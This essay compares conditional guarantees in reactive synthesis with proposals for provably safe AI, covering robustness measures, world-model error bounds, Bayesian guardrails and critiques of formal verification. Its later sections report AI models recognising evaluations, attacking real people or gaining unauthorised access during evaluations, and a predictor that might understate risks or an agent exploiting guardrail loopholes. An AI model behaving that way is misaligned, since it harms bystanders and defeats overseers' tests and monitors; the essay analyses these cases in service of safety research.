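- Don't be lazy: if the assumptions fail, still meet the guarantees as far as possible.
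- Never give up: if the environment could defeat every strategy, try anyway, because it may not do its worst.
- Cooperate: let the environment satisfy the assumptions, and help it where possible.

Ordinary synthesis aims only at correctness. Take the specification GF(o ∧ X i), where the system controls o and the environment controls i. The environment can keep i off forever, so a synthesis tool reports that the specification is unrealizable and returns no system. But a system that always keeps o on is clearly better to deploy than one that always keeps o off, because it satisfies the specification whenever i comes on infinitely often, and the other never does.

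The goals also change how a designer should score the four combinations of assumptions and guarantees. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Ordinary synthesis | Robust synthesis | Cooperative synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| true | false | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| false | true | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| false | false | 1 | 1 | 0 |

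Under the robust scoring, a system always scores higher by meeting the guarantees, but one that can't meet them still scores higher by breaking an assumption. Under the cooperative scoring, breaking an assumption lowers that system's score.

Bloem and colleagues compared eleven approaches, including ordinary synthesis, and found that each missed at least one goal. Robust synthesis, for example, designs the system for the worst case, so the system may do less than it could when the environment is friendlier.

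### Errors in proportion

One way to make a guarantee degrade gradually is to count errors on both sides. Bloem, Greimel and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Robust Systems*, call a system k-robust if, at every point of every run,

system errors ≤ k · environment errors + d

for some constant d. Since this allows up to d system errors even when the environment makes none, the designer still has to require ordinary correctness as well.

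Their example is the arbiter that must answer each request at the next step and assumes that the two clients never make requests at the same time. A double request counts as one environment error, and a missed grant or a double grant counts as one system error. The last column shows the result if the designer treats a double grant as ten times as bad as a missed grant.

| Response to a double request | System errors per double request | If a double grant counts as ten |
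|---|---|---|
| Never grant anything again | No limit, if the clients keep asking | No limit |
| Grant nothing at the next step, then carry on | 2 | 2 |
| Grant one request and drop the other | 1 | 1 |
| Grant both | 1 | 10 |

The researchers discuss the first three kinds of arbiter and prefer the one that drops a single request. The last row follows from the same definitions and shows how much robustness depends on the costs. With equal costs, the arbiter that lets two clients collide on the bus is exactly as robust as the one that makes a client ask again. The researchers let the user set the costs and mention that a collision might need a higher one.

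They also prove that for any finite machine, either its errors grow at most in proportion to the environment's, or finitely many environment errors can cause infinitely many system errors. An arbiter that stops granting requests after one double request is an example of the second case.

Counting works less well for liveness, because a client's failure to release the bus doesn't happen at any particular step. One alternative, according to the 2014 paper, is to count failed properties instead of failed steps. Another is to require the system to recover if safety violations eventually stop. Since any violation could be the last, the system has to try to recover after each one.

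The way a designer scores partial success matters too. *Quantitative Assume Guarantee Synthesis* gives the example of a car. The assumption A is the amount of fuel in the tank and the guarantee G is the distance the car drives, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The natural extension of "if … then" scores a run by the larger of 1 − A and G. If the car can drive at most a distance equal to its fuel, the best score it can guarantee is ½, because that is the most it can get from half a tank. But a car with a full tank also scores ½ if it drives only half as far as it could. Scoring by the ratio G/A still gives that car ½, but gives 1 to a car that drives as far as it can on half a tank.

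A proportional bound suits systems in which each error does little harm, such as a bus that drops one request for each double request. But a reactor that melts down once for each faulty sensor reading would also be "1-robust", so the designer of a dangerous system would need either to assign an enormous penalty to the worst errors or to provide a guarantee that holds in full despite some faults.

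### Recovering before the next fault

*Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Schewe and colleagues, 2012) aims for a guarantee of that kind. In the paper, a system is k-resilient if it can withstand any number of faults in total, as long as they come in groups of at most k, with enough fault-free time after each group for the system to recover. For example, if five computers run the same program and vote on the result, two can fail and the other three still outvote them. Once the system has repaired those two, two more can fail.

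The benefit can be large. Suppose an aeroplane flies for 20 hours, a component fails every ten hours on average, and each repair takes 36 seconds. The chance of more than three faults during the flight is about 14%, but the chance of four faults so close together that repairs can't keep up is about two in a billion. But this calculation treats faults as independent. If one fault in a hundred brought a second with it, perhaps because two computers shared a power supply, the chance of two faults in quick succession would rise from 0.2% to about 2%. Huang and colleagues also assume that fault detection and recovery are reliable.

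k-resilience replaces the assumption that components never fail with the assumption that no more than k fail at about the same time. This is a much better assumption, and maintenance records can help check it. But it is still an assumption, and the system may do anything once k + 1 components fail at about the same time.

Bloem and colleagues describe a later version for GR(1) that treats violated safety assumptions as the faults. When tolerating violations of some assumptions makes the system less able to tolerate violations of others, this version also shows the designer the possible trade-offs. It doesn't help the arbiter with next-step grants, which can only limit the damage because one double request already makes it impossible to meet all its guarantees.

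### Changing the assumption after it fails

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that even methods that limit the damage give designers little control over which guarantees are affected. The researchers instead repair the specification after a violation. In their version of the arbiter, a third party can lock the bus by switching off a signal a. The arbiter must never grant access to a locked bus, and the specification assumes G a, meaning that nobody ever locks it.

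Then somebody locks the bus. An earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the rule about locked buses, so the new arbiter could ignore the lock. Georgescu and colleagues show that the rule can be kept. If the assumption becomes GF a, meaning the bus is unlocked infinitely often, the arbiter can wait for the lock to end and still meet every guarantee.

They tested their method on five specifications, and it preserved all the original guarantees in each. Deleting the violated assumptions, and then any guarantees that had become impossible, lost some guarantees in three of the five. This is a good argument for weakening an assumption before giving up a guarantee. But the recorded violation doesn't show that whoever locked the bus will always unlock it, so GF a needs its own evidence. After the violation, the old controller also ran without any guarantee until the repair.

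### A small chance of error at every step

For AI, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a probabilistic way to account for an imperfect world model. Suppose a developer proves that a policy is safe for n steps relative to a model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

because this is the chance that the model is right all the way through.

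| Chance that the model is wrong at a step (ε) | Bound for 1,000 steps | Bound for 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.999% | 99% |

A model that is right 99.9% of the time guarantees safety over 1,000 steps with a probability of only about 0.37. To guarantee safety with 99% probability over a million steps, the error rate per step, ε, has to be close to 10⁻⁸. A car that makes ten decisions per second takes a million steps in about 28 hours.

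The bound is pessimistic in one respect, because many model errors do no harm, such as a wrong speed for a cyclist on the other side of a wall. A developer could tighten the bound by showing that only one error in a hundred matters, but that claim would need evidence too.

The bound also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that the model has been right so far*. Suppose the model is certain to fail at exactly one of 1,000 steps, with each step equally likely. Considered separately, every step has an error probability of 0.001, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 without an error is zero, not the 37% that the bound would give. If we know only the error rate for each step considered separately, the safe bound is 1 − nε. For ε = 10⁻⁸ and a million steps, both formulas give about 99%, so the distinction matters mainly when the guarantee is already weak.

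### Where would ε come from?

Dalrymple and colleagues offer the formula as a very simple example and don't say how to find ε. The obvious way is to compare the model's predictions with what happens. To be 95% confident that ε is below 10⁻⁸, a developer would need about 300 million steps without an error. At ten steps per second, that is roughly 8,300 hours of driving, which is quite feasible for a fleet of cars.

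But this calculation treats the steps as independent, even though two moments a tenth of a second apart on the same empty road are nearly the same test. It also requires somebody to recognise every error. That may be possible if the model rules certain events out, but if it only assigns them probabilities, a single event can't show that a probability was wrong. Above all, the calculation assumes future driving will resemble the test drives, a weakness it shares with relying on test miles alone.

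Conditions change as soon as the developer optimizes the policy. In their survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that when a system plans with a model, its search determines which parts of the model matter most, and that errors can accumulate over a predicted sequence of steps.

Delgrange's warehouse robot shows that a model's average error on training data can badly understate its error under a new policy. Suppose the robot took the shortcut on one trip in 10,000 during training, and the model is wrong only there. The model then fails on 0.01% of training trips. If the optimizer picks the shortcut for every trip because it is faster, the same model fails on 100% of trips.

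The relevant ε is therefore the error rate in the states that the finished policy visits. A developer can measure it only by running that policy before the guarantee exists, perhaps at low speed or with a safety driver. Each new version of the policy needs a new measurement. A measurement may also become outdated if the policy changes how people behave, as when drivers learn to cut in front of autonomous cars.

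Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI can carry out complicated plans very reliably, as it does in many of the most worrying scenarios, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the world is too chaotic to model, but it doesn't establish that developers can have such a model. An AI with a harmful plan only needs to predict the consequences of that plan, while a safety proof needs a model that is right about everything the AI might do under its policy, in a form that people or a verifier can use.

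### Keeping many models

A developer can also avoid relying on a single model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that uses many theories of the world and rejects an action if the action's estimated risk is too high. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. The updated probability is called the posterior.

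Their illustration is a committee whose members each hold a theory, and one of them is right. If the committee averages its members' risk estimates, the majority can drown out the member who is right. It is safer to listen to the most worried member whose theory is still plausible. Suppose an AI wants to open a valve in a chemical plant, and four theories remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the valve opens |
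|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 1% |
| C | 9% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average risk is about 3%, so a guardrail with a limit of 5% would let the AI open the valve. The cautious guardrail needs a rule for which theories still count. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk estimate among the theories kept, provided that

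α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

If each of the four theories has a prior of 25%, a guarantee with 95% confidence needs α below 0.0125. With α = 0.012, the guardrail keeps A, B and C but drops D, so the bound on the risk is 20%. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0025. The guardrail then keeps D as well, and the bound rises to 90%. In both cases the guardrail rejects the action, which is right if C or D is true but unnecessary if A is true.

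The theorem holds even if the data don't come from a fixed distribution, which makes it more realistic than most results in learning theory. If the data are independent samples from one distribution, the guardrail can use a simpler rule and, after enough data, rely on the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

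The researchers tested the guardrails in a small game with ten actions. A hidden string of ten bits determined the average reward of each action, and a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the AI rarely exploded and earned little reward. With α close to one, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging. There are 1,024 possible strings, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem gives no guarantee once α reaches about 0.001, though larger values may still perform well.

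### Realizable in another sense

The theorems require the true theory to have a non-zero prior probability. In this game its prior was 1 in 1,024 because the researchers designed the game that way, but a developer working on the real world has no list of 1,024 possibilities to start from.

Learning theorists call this condition realizability, which is confusing for anyone who comes from reactive synthesis. In synthesis, a specification is realizable if some system can always satisfy it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that in learning theory, realizability means the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. A synthesis tool can decide whether a GR(1) specification is realizable without any information about the real environment. Whether a prior includes the true environment depends on what that environment is, so realizability in learning theory is much more like the truth of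 Ass.

Without this condition, the valve guardrail could fail however carefully it weighs theories A to D. If a worker connected the valve to the wrong pipe and none of the four theories allows for that, even the most pessimistic of them may underestimate the danger. *Embedded Agency* points out that the prediction errors of AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal Bayesian agent, can be limited without realizability, but the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* optimally need the condition.

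More data doesn't necessarily help if none of the theories being considered is true. With independent samples, the posterior concentrates on the theories that come closest to the true distribution overall, and these can be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose an accident happens on one trip in a million and a theory says one in ten million. In the long run, that theory will still end up with a higher posterior probability than a rival with the correct rate if it gives the ordinary events of a trip, such as traffic light changes, a probability just 0.0002% higher on average.

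Data may also fail to distinguish a true theory from a false one. Bengio and colleagues compare the theory "this variable is 1 when harm occurs" with "this variable is 1 when somebody records harm". As long as every harm gets recorded, both theories predict the same data, so their relative probabilities never change. If α is small enough, the cautious guardrail can keep both theories and block an action that would tamper with the records, while a guardrail that averages over the theories might not block it.

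The developer can add theories to make it more likely that the prior includes the true one. But each added theory may cause the guardrail to reject more actions, and with enough strange theories it will reject nearly all of them. The researchers list this excessive caution as an open problem. They also hope to work with partial theories, such as the stories people tell about what could go wrong, so that the prior might not need to contain one complete and correct theory.

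### Safe according to the posterior

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building such a guardrail from a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates the probability that another AI's action will cause harm. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior. The 2024 paper leaves open how to correct for the network's errors and how to ensure that the AI proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the network.

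*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related danger that the predictor itself might acquire goals and understate risks to pursue them. It proposes training the predictor on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The paper argues that a predictor could cause serious harm despite a guardrail only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. It argues that such predictors should be rare and that training does not directly favor them. It proves that training is unlikely to produce one, under assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are.

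This could be valuable, because a guardrail that pursues its own goals might be worse than none. But the proof measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, not by what happens in the world. The paper acknowledges this and excludes mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power.

Suppose nothing in the dataset suggests that two medicines are dangerous together. An honest predictor may then rate the advice to combine them as safe, and the guardrail will let it through. The patient is harmed, but the theorem still holds, because the advice was safe according to the posterior. To promise the patient anything, the developer must also assume that the prior and the data contain enough information to recognise the hazard.

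## Does the comparison with reactive synthesis hold for AI?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that developers can justify assumptions like these about the physical world. Formal proof works on systems with complete rules, such as programs and circuits, and nobody has complete rules for biology that a verifier could use. Even with those rules, developers would need detailed data about the starting conditions. To predict how a new virus would affect a patient, for example, they would need a precise description of the patient's body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

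Critics also point to the record of formal verification in engineering. Engineers used formal verification to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The proof ruled out certain faults in the code, but it didn't cover the landing itself or hardware faults such as a defective transistor in the onboard computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

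In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software testing library Hypothesis, objects to the framework's structure. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the safety problem because "you've just moved it around a bit", and the developer still has to convince people that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather see developers do threat modelling directly, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't happen. The talk still recommends formal verification as one of several methods, and mainly criticizes papers that promise too much.

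Moving a problem can still be progress if the new problem is easier. For the AMBA bus, the question of whether the arbiter will always serve its clients was partly replaced by whether slaves eventually report ready, which ARM's standard settles. The objection is much stronger for a chatbot, because checking whether a model of all its users is accurate is probably harder than checking whether the chatbot is safe.

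### Two versions of a DNA machine

Critics and defenders often argue about machines that synthesize DNA. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proving a sequence safe for humans would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders reply that the critics are attacking a much more ambitious proposal than the actual one.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose both versions. Their list of easy early applications includes synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens. Elsewhere they describe an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, relative to a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

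The modest version needs little more than a list of forbidden sequences and a machine that checks every order against it. Someone still has to confirm that the list is adequate and that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden back door. That seems feasible, but the proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. The critics are right that the ambitious version, which would cover them, requires biological knowledge that doesn't exist.

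### What known physics can prove

One of the framework's authors replied to the critics that physics does have complete rules for everyday purposes. The Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary human experience, and engineers have formal models of their own fields. Developers also don't need to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design systems that are easy to verify. Nor does a proof have to simulate anything. The author's example was a weight on a spring, which obeys

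m · a = −k · x

where m is the mass, a the acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting position. If v is the speed, the total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

and it changes at the rate v · (ma + kx), which is zero by the first equation. So ½kx² can never exceed E, and x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of one joule, the weight will never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting position, however long anyone waits.

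This answers part of the objection about data. The proof requires the energy and the stiffness but not the weight's exact position. The equation leaves out friction, but the proof still holds because friction can only remove energy. But if a passer-by pushes the weight and adds three joules, it can swing out to 20 centimetres. The laws of physics don't rule out the push, so the developer has to assume that nobody will touch the weight. In the same way, a verifier can't learn from a theory of particles that a worker has connected a valve to the wrong pipe.

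Safety is hard to prove in an open environment even when every rule is known. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a program never damages other computers. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an undiscovered bug in a database server on the internet. Each server follows exact rules, but to rule this out, the verifier would need a model of every server the program could reach.

When a reader asked whether anyone could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, the same author described the narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from AI attacks. The infrastructure would reject any request from an AI that didn't come with a proof that it obeys the rules. This aim is much easier to defend. Some of this protection already exists for software, but the author also wants social mechanisms that resist manipulation, and it's hard to see how to model those formally.

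### Every safety strategy rests on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general answer to the claim that the world is too complex to model. They argue that any strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that an AI meets a given specification, presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way.

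They are right that every strategy relies on such beliefs. Red-teaming assumes the testers are about as inventive as the attackers will be. The threat modelling that Hatfield-Dodds prefers assumes nobody has left an important threat off the list, the same weakness a world model has.

The further conclusion is less convincing. Doctors can establish that a medicine rarely causes serious side effects without knowing how it works, because clinical trials use real patients instead of a model of the human body, and so include interactions that nobody has thought of. For the same reason, running Maoz and Ringert's Lego forklift in a real room exposed a false assumption almost immediately. Real-world tests still rest on one large assumption, that the future will resemble the tests, but testers don't have to list everything it includes.

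But tests are poor at finding rare events. A trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 3% chance of including even one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 100,000. The assumption that the future will resemble the tests is also hard to check piece by piece, whereas someone can compare "pedestrians move at up to three metres per second" with traffic footage. Dalrymple and colleagues say that developers in other safety-critical industries must state the premises of their safety assessments, so regulators can challenge them. They also say that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections presumably helped too, but the theory gave engineers something definite to check.

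Making assumptions explicit therefore has value, but some assumptions never get written down. The belief that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it was too basic for anyone to state. Other assumptions can't be checked in advance. A developer could write down that patients will keep seeking second opinions after they learn to trust a medical adviser, but nobody can check that before the adviser is in use. Even a written, checkable assumption helps only if someone checks it. Chapar's developers stated what they needed from the network, then used a protocol that didn't provide it.

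Calling a learned model's assumptions "explicit" can mean very little. A neural network that simulates traffic stores all its assumptions as numbers. If it has learned that pedestrians never step out from behind a van, a regulator can't read that assumption in the file and object to it, but would have to think of the case and then query the model. The defence by Dalrymple and colleagues works best for world models that people have written or fully audited, which they concede may be impossible for an AI that deals with human users.

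### How an arbiter differs from an AI

The lessons from synthesis come from small problems. Even the AMBA specification is short, and all its signals are on or off. Thirty such signals give about a billion states. A street with fifty road users, each in one of 100 positions, has 10¹⁰⁰ states, not counting their speeds and intentions. A verifier would have to use a drastically simplified model of the street or rely on sampling, and it would often produce an estimate rather than the definite answer a synthesis tool gives.

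Much of the evidence also comes from students, benchmark specifications and a Lego robot. As Bloem and colleagues acknowledged in 2021, nobody in industry specifies real systems for synthesis. We therefore can't use the students' error rates to predict how often AI developers will write a false assumption. The logical results don't have this limitation, because a system that makes one assumption false satisfies Ass → Gua regardless of who wrote the specification or how long it is.

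Synthesis is also easier because its list of variables is fixed. An arbiter's designer may be wrong about how a client uses its request wire, but signals normally reach the arbiter only through its wires. A car can meet things that its world model has no variable for.

World models have some advantages. In synthesis, one double request can void the guarantee. A probabilistic model can assign a double request a small probability, which the verifier counts towards the total risk. A learned model can also improve as new data arrive, while a GR(1) assumption stays the same until somebody edits it. But the certificate applies only to the version of the model that the verifier used, so every revision needs a new proof.

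Computational difficulty is a less important difference than it may seem. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. LTL synthesis is far harder in the worst case, yet tools solve most of the benchmark problems. Young also argues that any specification of an external, ambiguous concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete, which matters more here. If Young is right, even a perfect world model would leave a gap in the guarantee, because the verifier would be checking an incomplete description of harm.

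### When the system can recognise a test

A capable AI may behave differently in testing than in deployment, whereas an arbiter behaves the same way on a test bench as in a finished product. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked an internal awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema criticises Anthropic for hardly estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, so the 43% doesn't show that the model behaves worse when it thinks no one is testing it. But it does make good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports more generally that several of the properties that make AI systems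 possible to monitor are weakening.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that tests can't easily rule out a system that recognises the test environment and subverts the evaluation. This is a good argument for proofs, because a proof about the system's policy covers every situation the world model allows, so there is no separate test for the system to recognise.

Proving anything about the policy is difficult. Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools, and that a proof that treats its floating-point numbers as real numbers would be irrelevant. A developer could instead observe the AI and assume that it will keep behaving the same way, but this assumption is false from the start if the AI behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Verifying each output before anyone acts on it would be safer, because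 this requires no assumption about the AI's behaviour. The framework allows this, although the verifier still needs a world model to predict the output's effects.

An AI can also hold false assumptions of its own. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

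Synthesis has no equivalent of this, because an arbiter doesn't reason about whether its clients are real. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that such invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A monitor that reads the AI's reasoning and accepts its description of the environment would make the same mistake as the AI.

### What cheap proofs change

Formal proofs became much easier to produce in 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The theorem was the last open item on a 20-year-old list of 100 formalization challenges, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been formalizing a different proof. In November, Martin's *Safely scaling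 multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) described how a team of 1,000 agents had reproduced a formal proof of the theorem with general tools.

The classification of finite simple groups was a much larger job. This theorem lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, and its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

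The project also exposed faulty premises. Most of the problems in the published arguments were minor, such as typographical errors and dropped hypotheses, but 34 required noteworthy deviations from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, takes a different route from the published argument.

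Dropping a hypothesis makes the proof fail in Lean, which exposes the missing assumption. Similarly, the missing assumption in Pnueli's arbiter made the specification unrealizable. But Lean accepts a false statement about pedestrians as a premise, and the proof still succeeds, often more easily than it would with a true one.

Elementary probability shows how little a better proof can do about a doubtful premise:

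P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Suppose a developer has proved a risk bound of one in a million but thinks there is a 1% chance that the model used in the proof is wrong in some way that matters. The total bound is about 1%. A thousand times more work on the proof might reduce the proved bound to one in a billion, but the total would still be about 1%.

Proofs that take little effort can still improve the premises indirectly. When a proof takes many person-years, as seL4's did, nobody repeats it just to see which assumptions it could do without. If a proof takes a day, the developer can remove each assumption in turn and see whether the verifier still succeeds. The developer can also use a more cautious model, with pedestrians who may step out at any moment, even if the proof is much longer. Whenever new data change the model, the verifier can run again.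 This seems to me the most valuable effect of automated proof on safety guarantees, though I'm inferring it from how the methods work, and developers would have to choose to use the saved time this way.

### Can AI find the false premises?

AI systems can also look for false premises, with some success. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 often exposed a planted false rule, but it could test its guesses in the real game. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could criticise specifications and generate cases where two candidate specifications differ, which would give human reviewers a concrete choice to make.

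A larger search followed a real failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a misconfiguration.

An AI-assisted scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to have internet access. One of these contained the fourth incident, which happened in January but was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

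No human team could have read that much, so AI clearly helps. But the search worked because the false premise had left traces in a record, and no record exists yet of how drivers will react to autonomous cars. A search that finds nothing is also harder to check. If an AI reports that a test had internet access, an engineer can confirm it in the transcript, but if it reports that it found nothing, the developer has to trust the search, even though the first scan missed things.

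### Where conditional guarantees have worked

Conditional guarantees have a good record for some systems, including the distributed protocols that Fonseca and colleagues examined and the cryptographic library HACL*. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that engineers have written adequate world models by hand where the environment is "known or controllable", and give aircraft controllers as an example.

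In these fields, somebody can usually make the main premises true or find out that they are false. Manufacturers can follow ARM's standard, and programmers can replace an unreliable network protocol or add code that handles duplicate packets. Many people also rely on the same premises, so there is a good chance that someone will discover a false one, as happened with the processor behaviour behind Spectre. The guarantees are also narrow. seL4's proofs come with a list of assumptions and concern a kernel, not the safety of the aircraft or car it runs in.

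Self-driving cars are a harder case, although Dalrymple and colleagues list them alongside aircraft. A developer can make the premises easier to justify by restricting the cars to certain streets, speeds and weather, but this makes the cars less useful. The developer still can't control what pedestrians on those streets do.

For advanced AI, the closest equivalent to a controllable environment is one that the developer builds. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. The developer can describe what the prover will do without modelling human behaviour, but has to be sure that the AI has no other connection to the world. The same kind of assumption was false in the four Claude incidents, and an engineer could have tested it beforehand by trying to open an outside website from inside the evaluation.
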